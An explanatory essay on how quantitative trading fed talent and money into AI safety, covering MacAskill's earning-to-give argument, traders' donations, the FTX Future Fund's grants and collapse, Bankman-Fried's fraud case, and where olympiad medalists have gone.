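Ordinary bets don't work for the possibility that worries many AI safety researchers most, which is that AI kills everyone. A contract that pays $100 if that happens is worth nothing to its owner, so its price would stay near zero whatever traders believed. An optimist could instead pay a pessimist $100 now, in return for $200 in ten years if humanity is still here. But this amounts to a loan at about 7% a year. If both of them can save and borrow at 5%, the optimist should prefer the bet to a savings account whatever she thinks about AI, because her savings would be just as useless if everyone died. The pessimist should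 turn it down and borrow from a bank, where he would owe only $163. Their terms would depend more on interest rates than on how likely either of them thinks a catastrophe is.

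## Earning to give through quantitative trading

Trading also pays extremely well, and in 2011 the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill began telling graduates that this was a moral reason to go into finance. He gave a talk called "Want an ethical career? Become a banker" at the height of the Occupy protests, according to The Washington Post's *Join Wall Street. Save the world* (2013). He and his former student Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation named after the number of hours in a typical working life.

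### MacAskill's argument

In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), MacAskill wrote that a banker could earn well over £6 million, and that half of it would pay for several charity workers. If she turned down a charity job, somebody else would do it, but nobody else would make her donations. She could also give to the best cause she knew of, whereas a charity worker has less choice about where to work.

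MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, illustrated the argument with an imaginary graduate called Sophie. She can work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country at $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays $150,000 and give away two thirds. In the higher-paid job she still lives on $50,000, and her donations pay for two charity workers.

Charity jobs attract plenty of applicants, so the charity would still find a doctor if Sophie turned the job down. If she would save ten lives a week and the next applicant would save nine, hiring her saves only one more life a week. Somebody else would take the lucrative job too, but most well-paid people give little, so nearly all of Sophie's donations are money that charities wouldn't otherwise get.

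MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could fund two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she would have done in her own charity job would have happened without her. By these figures, she would do 40 times as much good by earning to give as by taking the charity job (two times ten, divided by a half). He called the figures conservative, though 80,000 Hours (2011) had claimed only that a banker's donations might help ten times as many people as an aid worker would.

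Most of the 40 comes from the factor of ten, which has little to do with salaries. MacAskill cited an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one, so a donor who chooses carefully can easily do more good than a worker who takes whatever job is available. But a graduate with an offer from the best charity she knows gains nothing from being able to choose where to give, so for her the factor is one and the 40 falls to 4.

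He also pointed out that a donor can switch causes more easily than someone who works directly on one. A trader who gave to malaria charities in 2012 could switch to AI safety in 2015 without changing jobs.

### The sum for someone who could do AI safety research

Suppose a trader donates $200,000 a year, enough to pay for two AI safety researchers. If she became a researcher herself, she would add the value of her work minus the value of the work the next applicant would have done in the same post.

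| Her own research is worth | The next applicant's is worth | She gives | Research adds | Giving adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | all she planned | 0.1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 (nobody else would do it) | all she planned | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 (nobody else would do it) | half | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | all she planned | 2.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | half | 2.1 | 1 |

For an ordinary researcher, the advantage of giving falls from twentyfold to twofold if nobody else would take the research job. If she also gives only half as much as she planned, the advantage disappears. If she would be three times as good as the people she could hire, she should probably do the research.

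A trader who plans to donate for 30 years, but has a 5% chance each year of permanently abandoning the plan, can expect to donate for about 16 years. If the chance is 10%, the trader can expect to donate for fewer than ten. Researchers also leave their field, so a fair comparison would discount their work as well.

The second row of the table overstates the value of donating. If nobody else could do the research job, the donor's $200,000 may not hire two people who can do equally good work. Donations are most valuable when organisations keep turning away good applicants because they cannot afford to pay them, which is also when any one applicant is easiest to replace. So most of the argument depends on whether a field is shorter of money or of people, and that can change within a few years.

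MacAskill's assumption about the replacement trader usually matters less. If the person who would otherwise have had Sophie's $150,000 job would have given away 2% of the salary, her donations of $100,000 a year add $97,000. But if that person was also an effective altruist and would have given half, she adds just $25,000, plus whatever good the other candidate does elsewhere. The replacement is more likely to be an effective altruist when a careers organisation sends many of its readers to the same few firms.

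MacAskill did not follow his own advice to earn to give. He told The Washington Post that he shouldn't work in the City of London because he could influence people. In the table's terms, he was valuing his own direct work at far more than one unit.

### Why trading, and how recruits heard of it

The argument applies to any well-paid job, and MacAskill's first example was a banker, but quantitative trading better suited the people who were listening. Todd (2014), in *Trading in quantitative hedge funds (for earning to give)*, called it one of the best career opportunities for someone with strong quantitative skills. The version on the 80,000 Hours website puts median lifetime earnings for a new entrant at $250,000 to $750,000 a year and the mean at over $1 million. It particularly recommends Jane Street for its fast growth, high pay and good culture.

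Quantitative trading also has fewer of the drawbacks that put mathematicians off banking. According to 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give in quantitative trading*, traders often work 45 to 60 hours a week, compared with 60 to 80 in entry-level investment banking, and the culture is "nerdy". At a few firms, including Jane Street, people can earn seven figures fairly quickly without a graduate degree.

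Some recruits came to earning to give through philosophy. Jason Trigg, a computer science graduate who wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm, told the Post that he thought he had got the idea from reading Peter Singer. Singer's best-known argument is that if you would ruin your shoes to save a child drowning in a pond, you should also give money to save a child dying far away.

Matt Wage took a seminar with Singer at Princeton and helped found a student chapter of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income. Before graduating, he arranged a finance internship and promised to give away half his salary, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Giving what they can*.

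80,000 Hours also published advice from Joe Mela, a member with more than five years' trading experience, and offered free coaching to people who wanted to earn to give in the industry. By its own count, it helped dozens of people plan earning-to-give careers and introduced them to mentors.

### What traders gave, and to what

Wage turned down a postgraduate place at Oxford for a job at an arbitrage trading firm. He said he donated more than $100,000 in 2013, about half his pre-tax income (Kristof, 2015, *The Trader Who Donates Half His Pay*). One of his main charities was the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets and which Trigg also supported. At the estimate Kristof used, $3,340 to save one child's life, $100,000 would save about 30 children.

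80,000 Hours wrote in *Alex Gordon-Brown on making millions for charity each year* that by 2017 it knew several people who could give over $1 million a year from quantitative trading. Gordon-Brown, a trader in London, had by then given hundreds of thousands of pounds in three and a half years. He has worked for a quantitative trading firm and later a hedge fund, neither of which he names in his account of his first ten years of giving.

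In that decade he and his wife gave £1.5 million, or 46% of their combined gross income. They paid about £700,000 in tax and split the rest almost equally between spending and saving. About half the donations went to global poverty, 45% to building the effective altruism community, and 5% to everything else. Four recipients got close to £250,000 each: Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, the Against Malaria Foundation, and funds run by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities.

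Gordon-Brown also argues that most people with his background would be bankers anyway, so a banker who gives should be compared with a banker who doesn't, rather than with a doctor, as is usual. When someone like that earns to give, the world loses no direct work and the whole donation is a gain.

Traders gave a much larger sum elsewhere. In February 2022, in Marginal Revolution's *A big thank you to Jane Street*, the economist Tyler Cowen thanked "a number of people at Jane Street" for giving more than $20 million to Emergent Ventures, his programme of grants for people with ambitious ideas, and to its Indian branch. They had also given a significant sum to Fast Grants, which paid for research on Covid-19. The donors had been anonymous, and still did not want their names published.

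Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, so $20 million would have funded the whole field for two years at that rate. Cowen did not say how many people gave the money or over how long, and some of them may have supported AI safety as well. But traders at the firm that 80,000 Hours recommended by name clearly had other interests, so the fact that a rich trader donated does not show that the money went to AI safety.

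Early gifts from traders to MIRI or similar groups are much harder to document. Some money supported AI safety only indirectly. Gordon-Brown recalls that in 2014 he and his wife supplied more than 15% of the budget of 80,000 Hours, which was then very small. The organization did not narrow its focus to helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence until 2025, so it is unclear how much of a 2014 gift should count as AI safety funding.

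### Whether finance does harm

One reader replied to MacAskill's 2011 post in the character of a professional hit-man asking to join 80,000 Hours. The hit-man said that he would earn ten times as much as the banker and give half of it away, and that another hit-man would do the work if he turned it down.

MacAskill answered with the doctrine of double effect, which allows people to cause harm as an unintended side effect of pursuing a much greater good. A hitman intends harm, while a banker who hurts somebody through the markets does not. When the reader objected that a drunk driver doesn't intend harm either, MacAskill replied that the drunk driver isn't pursuing a greater good.

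In his 2013 paper, MacAskill imagined a trader whose wheat speculation makes food prices less stable for the poor. He argued that she may still be right to take the job if her donations do far more good than her trading does harm, and that the case for taking it is stronger if she avoids damaging trades that her replacement would have made.

Trading firms pay so much because candidates are not interchangeable, which weakens the last point. A trader worth $1 million a year to her firm probably contributes more to the effects of trading, good or bad, than her replacement would.

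The donations may also be too small to make up for the damage. A later post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog quotes a critic called Allen, who said he had spent more than three decades on Wall Street. He said that to undo the harm they had caused, everyone involved in turning mortgages into securities would have to give more to charity than they had ever made.

Quantitative traders can reasonably deny responsibility for the 2008 financial crisis, because investment banks seem to have driven it. 80,000 Hours thinks the main worry about quantitative trading is that there is too much of it. Firms may be using talented people in a contest that only decides which firm gets the money, as in poker. If so, a trader who donates her winnings moves money from other traders to charity, which is an improvement. Trading may also do some good by making prices more accurate and investments easier to sell.

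Comparing trading to poker is less reassuring when pension funds lose the money. High-frequency trading might also make markets less stable, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. 80,000 Hours discourages people from any style of trading that might increase this risk.

80,000 Hours has also dropped the boldest part of MacAskill's argument, and now tells readers not to take a job that causes significant harm, even if they think they could do more good overall. It still recommends quantitative trading to some people because it thinks the work itself is roughly neutral.

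### Whether donors keep giving

The columnist David Brooks warned Trigg that people come to resemble those they spend their days with. He thought someone who joined a hedge fund to fight malaria would gradually care more about the hedge fund and less about malaria.

MacAskill had considered this risk, along with the risks of burning out in a job one hates and of never getting a lucrative job. He suggested that donors announce their plans publicly, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or even sign a legally binding deed. He also argued that these risks don't make charity work the more ethical choice, because they come from some young people's weakness of will. That argument may be philosophically right, but a careers adviser has to predict what graduates will actually do.

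Gordon-Brown's experience mostly counts against Brooks. His household income is in the top 1% in Britain, and the family spends about as much as a household at the 90th percentile. He enjoys trading, and thinks that people who would hate it should not do it for the money. Around 2021 he was tempted to stop giving because effective altruists had started to treat earning to give as odd, not because his colleagues had expensive tastes. He wondered why he should give money that effective altruists seemed to think was worthless.

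He burned out in 2018 after several personal and professional problems came at once, which greatly reduced what he could earn and give. He thinks his yearly risk of losing his commitment is higher than the return he could expect from shares after inflation, so he gives now instead of investing to give later. If that return is about 5%, his estimate is at or above the rate that halves the expected giving from a thirty-year plan. He also kept giving long enough to write about it, and people who quietly stop after three years seldom publish an account.

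### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours' *Policy careers* said that the early "Banker vs. Aid Worker" publicity campaign had misled many people into thinking the organisation existed to promote high-earning careers.

80,000 Hours (2015) asked four of its staff in July 2015 what share of altruistic graduates from good universities who were open to any career should aim to earn to give in the long term. They answered 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%. The author regretted how the organisation had presented earning to give, not having realised how memorable the idea would be or how hard it would be to get journalists to write about anything else.

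The figures were low mainly because money had become easier to find. Effective altruist organisations said they needed talented people more than funds. Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, intended to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy were putting millions into AI safety, which had been an extremely obscure cause two years earlier. MacAskill's argument had assumed that nobody else would make Sophie's donations, but large foundations were now looking for the same projects and might fund them without her.

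In *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, Hurford suggested that the share of people earning to give should be closer to 50%, and perhaps as high as 80%. The right share depends heavily on how much each donor gives. If a post costs $100,000 and donors give $20,000 each, a movement needs five donors for every worker, so 83% of its members would be donors. If the donors are traders who give $200,000 each, it needs one donor for every two workers, or 33% of its members. A billionaire donor would lower the share much further.

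*Should you switch away from earning to give*, a follow-up to the 2015 poll, warned that effective altruism would be in a very precarious position if it depended heavily on one or a few donors. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX in 2022 confirmed the danger. The follow-up also reported that only 10% of people at an effective altruism conference planned to earn to give in the long term, fewer than the poll had recommended.

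Having more traders would only partly solve the problem. Their pay is uneven, with the mean well above the median, so a few of the most successful would still supply much of the money. They also work in the same industry, so a change in regulation could hurt them all at once.

Gordon-Brown noticed effective altruists becoming friendlier to donors in 2023, when several organisations could not meet their funding needs. Todd (2023), the current review of quantitative trading, says that most people's best options involve working directly on important problems. It rates trading "sometimes recommended", while the older review rates it "recommended". By May 2026, 80,000 Hours listed earning to give under "Other top paths", below its careers in AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* says the path should be on the shortlist for some readers.

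A trader who gave $1 million to AI safety in 2017 would have supplied about a ninth of the field's money. In 2025, the same gift would have been less than 0.25% of what one funder, Coefficient Giving, spent on AI safety. Coefficient's staff told 80,000 Hours that they could give away more if they had more people to assess grants. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, but other large funders reported the same problem. If funders lack the staff to give away the money they already have, another $1 million from a trader may also go unspent for a while.

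A trader can avoid the queue by finding projects herself. 80,000 Hours suggests traders act as "angel donors", who pay for promising new projects that larger funders can expand later. But traders have full-time jobs. One donor, quoted in the EA Forum's *Effective giving*, found it hard to support unconventional projects without the expertise or the time to acquire it. Gordon-Brown spends about 50 hours a year deciding where to give, and mostly prefers established institutions. He thinks one-off grants to promising individuals take too much of the funder's time and cause the recipients too much heartache.

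## From Alameda Research to the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT when he met MacAskill in 2013. According to TIME, MacAskill persuaded him to earn to give. Bankman-Fried went to work at Jane Street, and in the autumn of 2017 he founded Alameda Research to trade cryptocurrencies. Five years later, his companies were bankrupt. By then, a fund that he and his colleagues financed had backed at least 76 projects on AI.

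### Money and staff from the movement

Bankman-Fried's co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that runs conferences and supports student groups. He had been one of her biggest donors there, according to DL News, which draws on Michael Lewis's book about him. Her early success at cryptocurrency arbitrage made him want to work with her.

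Arbitrage means buying something in one market and selling it for more in another. If a bitcoin costs $10,000 on one exchange and $10,200 on another, a trader who buys on the first and sells on the second makes 2% before fees, if nothing goes wrong. Her profit depends on how much money she can trade. Alameda started with about $500,000, left over from Bankman-Fried's Jane Street bonus. In this example, that would earn $10,000 per trade. With $100 million, Alameda would earn $2 million, until its own trades closed the gap between the two prices.

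Lewis says that wealthy altruists lent Alameda $170 million within a few months. Semafor's *Charity money launched Sam Bankman-Fried’s empire* identifies two of these lenders, both backers of effective altruism. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, lent $6 million in January 2018, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lent $110 million in the cryptocurrency ether.

The interest rate was 43%. If that was the yearly rate, Alameda owed these two lenders about $50 million a year in interest, which it had to cover before it could earn anything for charity. A lender who could safely make 5% elsewhere would break even at that rate if the chance of default were about 27% and a default meant losing everything. So the lenders were not simply doing a fellow altruist a favour. Still, few banks would have lent $110 million at any rate to a firm a few months old, run by a man in his mid-twenties, and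 it probably helped that he and the lenders belonged to the same small movement.

Alameda also hired effective altruists. Several helped set up the firm, and one early employee gave up a company they had founded in order to join.

### The split of April 2018

By early 2018 Alameda's trading systems had lost about $14 million, though nobody could work out the exact figure, and $4 million worth of the cryptocurrency XRP was missing. These details come from a summary of Lewis's book on the website of Binance, a rival exchange. A former employee quoted in Fox Business' *Early Alameda staffers quit after battling Sam Bankman-Fried over risk, compliance concerns* gave a similar account: "We ended up not really knowing how much money we even had."

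Some of Bankman-Fried's colleagues offered to buy him out and said they would leave if he refused. He refused, and Lewis writes that Mac Aulay, the rest of the management team and half the employees left on 9 April. Mac Aulay later wrote on Twitter that she had resigned "in part due to concerns over risk management and business ethics".

The complaints reached her former employer, the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2018 its trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda and took no action, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*. The trustees could have decided how much their charity should depend on Alameda's owner, though they had no authority to make a private trading firm keep better accounts.

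### How the Future Fund gave money away

Bankman-Fried founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 2019. Unlike a firm such as Alameda, an exchange holds its customers' money. Alameda's lenders had accepted high risk in return for high interest, while customers who left bitcoin at FTX expected it to remain there. FTX reached a peak valuation of $32 billion, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal rejected unanimously*.

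At the end of February 2022 the FTX Foundation, the company's charitable arm, launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. EA Forum's *Future Fund* lists a team of five: Nick Beckstead (formerly of Open Philanthropy), Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill. MacAskill had advised Bankman-Fried nine years earlier to earn money for good causes.

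The team tried several methods at once to learn how to give away a lot of money quickly. That June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| Who chose the project | Grants and investments | Total | Those for AI | Total for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
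| Staff, from an open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

(The fund rounded its figures, so the columns do not add up exactly.)

The fund's open call gave anyone three weeks to apply. It received over 1,700 applications and accepted 4%. The staff had hoped to attract company founders who sympathised with the fund's aims but had never worked on them. Most of the applications that interested them came instead from effective altruists or people already working in the fund's areas.

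A reader pointed out that three weeks is not long for an outsider with a full-time job to hear about a fund and think of a good project. Another, who followed both effective altruism and cryptocurrency, learned of the fund by chance only in mid-April, after the call had closed. A reader of the launch post, *Announcing the Future Fund*, had already worried that insiders would get the money and that people with different perspectives would be put off.

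The fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to spend on projects of their own choosing. Staff checked each regrantor's proposals for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved them within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the number and quality of their grants, but more than half had made none by June.

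One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, liked it, and offered to pay him to work on the subject full-time. The student had a law firm offer that would soon expire, so a foundation that needed three months to decide would have lost him. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and he took it.

The fund thought that it would not otherwise have heard about most of the projects its regrantors found, and that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. Regranting was the staff's favourite method and produced 60 of the 76 AI grants. But it favoured people a regrantor knew, and the regrantors' names were not public, so an applicant could not simply write to one.

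One reader asked for a list of the regrantors' names, but others objected. They said applicants would tailor their proposals to a particular regrantor's blog, and regrantors would start to question why people were being nice to them at parties. One opponent of the list admitted that secrecy could encourage nepotism, but thought the open call compensated by letting people without connections apply. By then the fund had decided not to hold another open call for at least a couple of months.

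Another reader suggested testing whether the grants did any good by comparing the projects on either side of the cut-off a few years later, as Agarwal and Gaule had done to test the effect of an IMO medal. FTX's collapse made the test much less useful because it threatened the winning projects' funding.

### What AI safety received

The $20 million for AI was 15% of the total. Biological risks received $30 million and the effective altruism movement $34 million. Using entries in the fund's grants database through 1 August 2022, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that AI safety projects received about $32 million, more than three times what the whole field received in 2017.

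The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, received $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022. Ought received $5 million to build Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor at Cornell, received $1.5 million for himself, students and colleagues to work on alignment theory. The Alignment Research Center, also a non-profit, received $1.25 million. AI Impacts received up to $250,000 to repeat a survey asking AI researchers when machines would outperform people.

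Many of the grants were far smaller. More than twenty university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for a summer of study or research, mostly on AI safety. Another grant of up to $490,000 paid for a nine-week course in machine learning and safety for as many as 100 students.

The fund also paid for the kind of recruiting that the summer camps did, mostly under headings other than AI. It gave $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship, $300,000 to a new organisation that would search the world for exceptional young students, and $2 million to the team that runs LessWrong. The 15% for AI therefore understates how much the fund did for AI safety, though it is impossible to say by how much, because many of the people this money reached would have gone on to work on something else.

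### The collapse

FTX failed in November 2022. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the exchange could not pay them because it had secretly passed much of the money to Alameda. An exchange can hide such a shortfall for a long time because new deposits roughly balance withdrawals on a normal day. If it owes customers $10 billion but has only $2 billion on hand, it fails when they try to withdraw more than $2 billion at once.

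FTX, Alameda and dozens of related companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). Three of Bankman-Fried's four closest deputies pleaded guilty. They testified that he had told them to use customers' deposits to cover shortfalls at Alameda, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*.

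A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

### The Anthropic shares and the appeal

The assets FTX left behind included shares in Anthropic. According to Unchained, FTX had paid $500 million for about 8% of the company in 2021, through a subsidiary called Clifton Bay. *How FTX's collapse impacts AI* lists this investment alongside $30 million that the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. It makes little sense to add the investment to the grants, because FTX could sell the shares again.

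A group of customers objected to the bankruptcy managers' plan to sell the Anthropic shares, but the court approved the sale after the two sides compromised, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. In March 2024 the managers agreed to sell 29.5 million shares, two thirds of the stake, to 24 buyers at about $30 each. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reports that the largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment of Abu Dhabi, took 16.6 million shares for $500 million. Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, bought 3.3 million for $100 million. Funds managed by Fidelity bought nearly 1.5 million for over $44 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*.

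At that price FTX's whole stake was worth about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times its cost. If Jane Street's shares have since risen fiftyfold, as the Chinese article on its investment claimed, the shares that the managers sold for $884 million would now be worth about $44 billion, four times the combined losses of customers, investors and lenders. But the managers' job in 2024 was to pay people back, so they could hardly have gambled on such a rise.

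Bankman-Fried has emphasized such gains, arguing on appeal that FTX had always owned enough to repay everyone and had only run short of cash. The Second Circuit Court of Appeals rejected his appeal on 12 June 2026, relying partly on *Kousisis v. United States*, which the Supreme Court had decided the year before. Under that ruling, a person who lies to get someone's money commits fraud even without intending the victim to end up poorer. White explains in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that the judges held the later value of FTX's investments had no bearing on his guilt.

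The court was right on this point because FTX's customers were carrying the risk of investments they did not know about. They would have borne the loss if Anthropic had failed, but FTX's owners would have kept the gain if FTX had survived.

In September 2026 Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to overturn his conviction. He argues that if losses are irrelevant to guilt, the trial judge should not have let prosecutors suggest that customers had lost huge sums while stopping the defence from showing that they would get their money back (The Block, *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction*, 2026). This argument is better than the claim that FTX was solvent, because it concerns the fairness of the trial. But the Second Circuit had already found that he had plenty of opportunity to tell the jury his side, and that more testimony about his hopes for the investments might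 have confused jurors. The Supreme Court should decide before the end of 2026 whether to hear the case.

### Grants that stopped and grants that had to go back

The Future Fund's team resigned as FTX collapsed. At that point the FTX Foundation and related non-profits said they had given away $190 million. Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) warned that recipients might lose money they had already received, as well as money the fund had only promised.

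Bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company recover some payments made shortly before it failed, so that those it paid last don't do better than those it still owed. According to the overview of AI safety funding, grantees had to return many donations made after 11 August 2022, three months before FTX's bankruptcy.

In October 2023 the managers also asked the court for permission to demand records from the Center for AI Safety about the $6.5 million it had received from FTX, some of which dated from May 2022. They said the center had not responded to requests for a voluntary account of the money, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*.

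A demand for repayment can leave a charity worse off than if it had never received the grant. Suppose a charity received $100,000 in September 2022 and spent it on a researcher's salary. If the estate then demands the money back, the charity has to repay it with what other donors gave for other work. Even a charity that never received a demand had reason to leave its grant unspent until it was sure that no demand would come.

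Open Philanthropy invited applications from organisations that the collapse had hurt, in a post by Bastian Stern, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. The rescue was sensible, but it made the surviving organisations more dependent on the one very large funder that remained.

### Trust, warnings and the fraud

Effective altruism was a large part of why Bankman-Fried rose so fast and why his money reached AI safety so quickly. It gave him a reason to go into finance, a co-founder, early staff and lenders, and later a team to give the money away. These people had friends in common and agreed about what mattered, so a regrantor could explain a project in a paragraph and the fund could approve it in three days. The process was this fast partly because they skipped questions they would have asked a stranger.

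It does much less to explain the fraud. Investors with no particular interest in the movement also trusted FTX, and lost $1.7 billion. The colleagues who quit in 2018 included some of the most committed effective altruists in the firm. The crime was also an old-fashioned one. Bankman-Fried told customers that their money was safe, spent it and falsified the records. The appeals court said he spent it on property, political donations and investments, among other things. At the sentencing, Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried had known it was wrong and had "made a very bad bet about the probability of getting caught".

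The movement's leaders may still have been at fault for ignoring warnings. In TIME, Alter (2023) reported that people had repeatedly told them, from 2018 on, that Bankman-Fried was "unethical, duplicitous, and negligent" in running Alameda. One person who had worked closely with MacAskill told the magazine that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich. MacAskill has said he heard about the dispute only afterwards and had no view on which side was more in the right.

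Even some critics do not claim that anyone knew about the fraud. One, commenting on *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, had friends who worked at Alameda in its first six months and had gathered that most of the staff were unhappy with Bankman-Fried. The commenter explicitly said they were not claiming that the movement's leaders or the fund's team knew of any crime.

*Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by someone who worked at Alameda for about three months in early 2018, divides the accusation into two parts. One is that the people who left knew enough about Bankman-Fried's character to predict something bad would happen. The other is that they told the movement's leaders, who did too little. FTX did not exist when the writer and the others left in 2018, so they had no first-hand knowledge of what it later did with Alameda.

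The events of 2018 showed that Bankman-Fried kept poor accounts and that capable people had refused to go on working for him. Neither group could fairly be expected to predict the fraud from this, but it was enough to justify ordinary precautions, such as asking for independently audited accounts and not hiring staff on the basis of his promises. His later success was weak evidence against the complaints, because a reckless trader who gets lucky can also become very rich, but it may have made the complaints look like resentment.

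Precautions by the Future Fund might not have exposed anything. Its staff checked regrantors' proposals for conflicts of interest, and the June update describes no similar check on the company that supplied the money. But anyone who had asked where the money came from would have been relying on records that Bankman-Fried was falsifying. Grantees could have protected themselves more easily by keeping several months' salaries in reserve and finding a second donor, although in 2022 many had no other donor offering nearly as much.

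## How many researchers and how much money come this way now

No one seems to have published a count of the AI safety researchers who competed in olympiads, or a figure for how much of the field's money has come from trading since FTX failed. But several people have traced the careers of olympiad medalists, and reporters have followed the hiring and the largest donors, which is enough for a rough estimate.

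### Where the gold medalists went

*Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up*, by the newsletter writer xquant, has the most detailed count of gold medalists. In the late 1990s, 75% to 95% of each year's IMO gold medalists went on to a PhD. By the early 2010s, the share had fallen to 60% to 80%.

Some of the variation within each period is luck. Fewer than 40 people won gold in a typical year of the late 1990s, so five of them choosing differently would change that year's figure by more than twelve percentage points. The fall between the two periods is less likely to be luck, because it continued over many years. The percentages themselves are less certain than the downward trend. Agarwal and colleagues' figure for the 2000 IMO was only 65%, though it included silver medalists and probably missed some doctorates.

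xquant's best guess is that jobs in technology and finance have improved. AI companies can't have had much to do with it, since someone who won gold in 2011 was probably choosing between a PhD and a job in about 2015, the year OpenAI began. Trading firms could have. One former contestant commented that they had taken part in three olympiads beyond the national level and owned eight Jane Street T-shirts, and that many of their contemporaries were seriously considering a trading career.

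Few people are involved, however. The IMO awarded about 50 golds a year in the early 2010s, so a fall of 15 percentage points means that seven or eight more medalists a year skipped the PhD. AI safety would have gained only that many people a year if all of them had joined the field.

The gold medalists have also become much easier for recruiters to find, because about half have gone to MIT in recent years, compared with none in 1995.

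### Counting medalists in three subjects

In 2026 the venture capitalist Deedy Das published a much larger tally. His program searched the web for about 18,000 people who had won medals at the international olympiads in mathematics, informatics and physics over 25 years, and found about half of them. *IMO/IOI奖牌得主18000人追踪* (听雨, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, reports that of those who had finished their studies, 36% were in academia, 22% in software and technology, and 12% in finance, while 5% had founded companies. Google employed the most, at 6%. Jane Street came third with 47 medalists, while OpenAI had 38 and Anthropic 15.

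The half of medalists Das did not find could change these percentages a great deal. If 12% of those he found work in finance, the true share of all medalists could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others do, to 56%, if all of them do. The researcher Kareem Carr pointed out that successful people are easier to find online. Das accepted this but thought the direction of his conclusions would still hold.

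Traders may be an exception to Carr's rule, because some of the most successful are very hard to find. xquant noticed that medalists who join Renaissance Technologies, a secretive hedge fund, disappear from the internet almost immediately. Staff at AI companies publish papers and announce their new jobs, so Das's tally probably understates the number of medalists in trading relative to AI.

Das also had trouble tracing Chinese names, which is a serious gap because China has come first at the IMO 25 times. A user of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu filled part of this gap by looking up 43 Chinese and 38 American members of the 2006–2016 IMO teams. Of the 43 Chinese contestants, 39 had a PhD. Twenty worked in academia, seven at quantitative funds and five at technology companies, and three coached school students for contests. Eleven teams of six have 66 places, so this count is also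 incomplete unless many students competed more than once.

All seven Chinese contestants at quantitative funds had finished a PhD first, whereas the Americans who left academia tended to go straight from their first degree to a technology or finance job. So the fall in PhDs that xquant found probably did not come from China. The same user found that 16 Chinese and American team members had interned at quantitative trading firms since 2014, ten of them at Jane Street. Few of these counts are complete, but they consistently show that most medalists whose careers are known did not go into trading, and that Jane Street is unusually good at attracting those who did.

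### From AI companies to AI safety

OpenAI and Anthropic together employed 53 of the medalists Das found, slightly more than Jane Street alone. Not all 53 are AI safety researchers. For example, Alex Wei, who won gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, led the OpenAI project whose model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, which was work on mathematical ability rather than safety. Former IMO medalists graded the model's proofs, and xquant found advertisements offering other medalists up to $65 an hour to write proofs for AI companies to use as training material.

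Traders who move to AI companies don't necessarily do so for safety reasons either. Aron Thomas and Charles Guo, who left Jane Street for Anthropic in 2025, told Bloomberg that the excitement of the next big thing had attracted them (republished by Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Guo added that AI would change so much that being involved seemed important. Anthropic said that traders' skills overlapped with the work of making AI "safer and more capable", a description that covers nearly everything the company does.

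No source breaks down the 53 medalists by type of work. If a fifth of them work on safety, that is about eleven people, or perhaps twenty if Das's program missed as many medalists at these companies as it did elsewhere. Medalists at Google, universities and non-profits would add some more.

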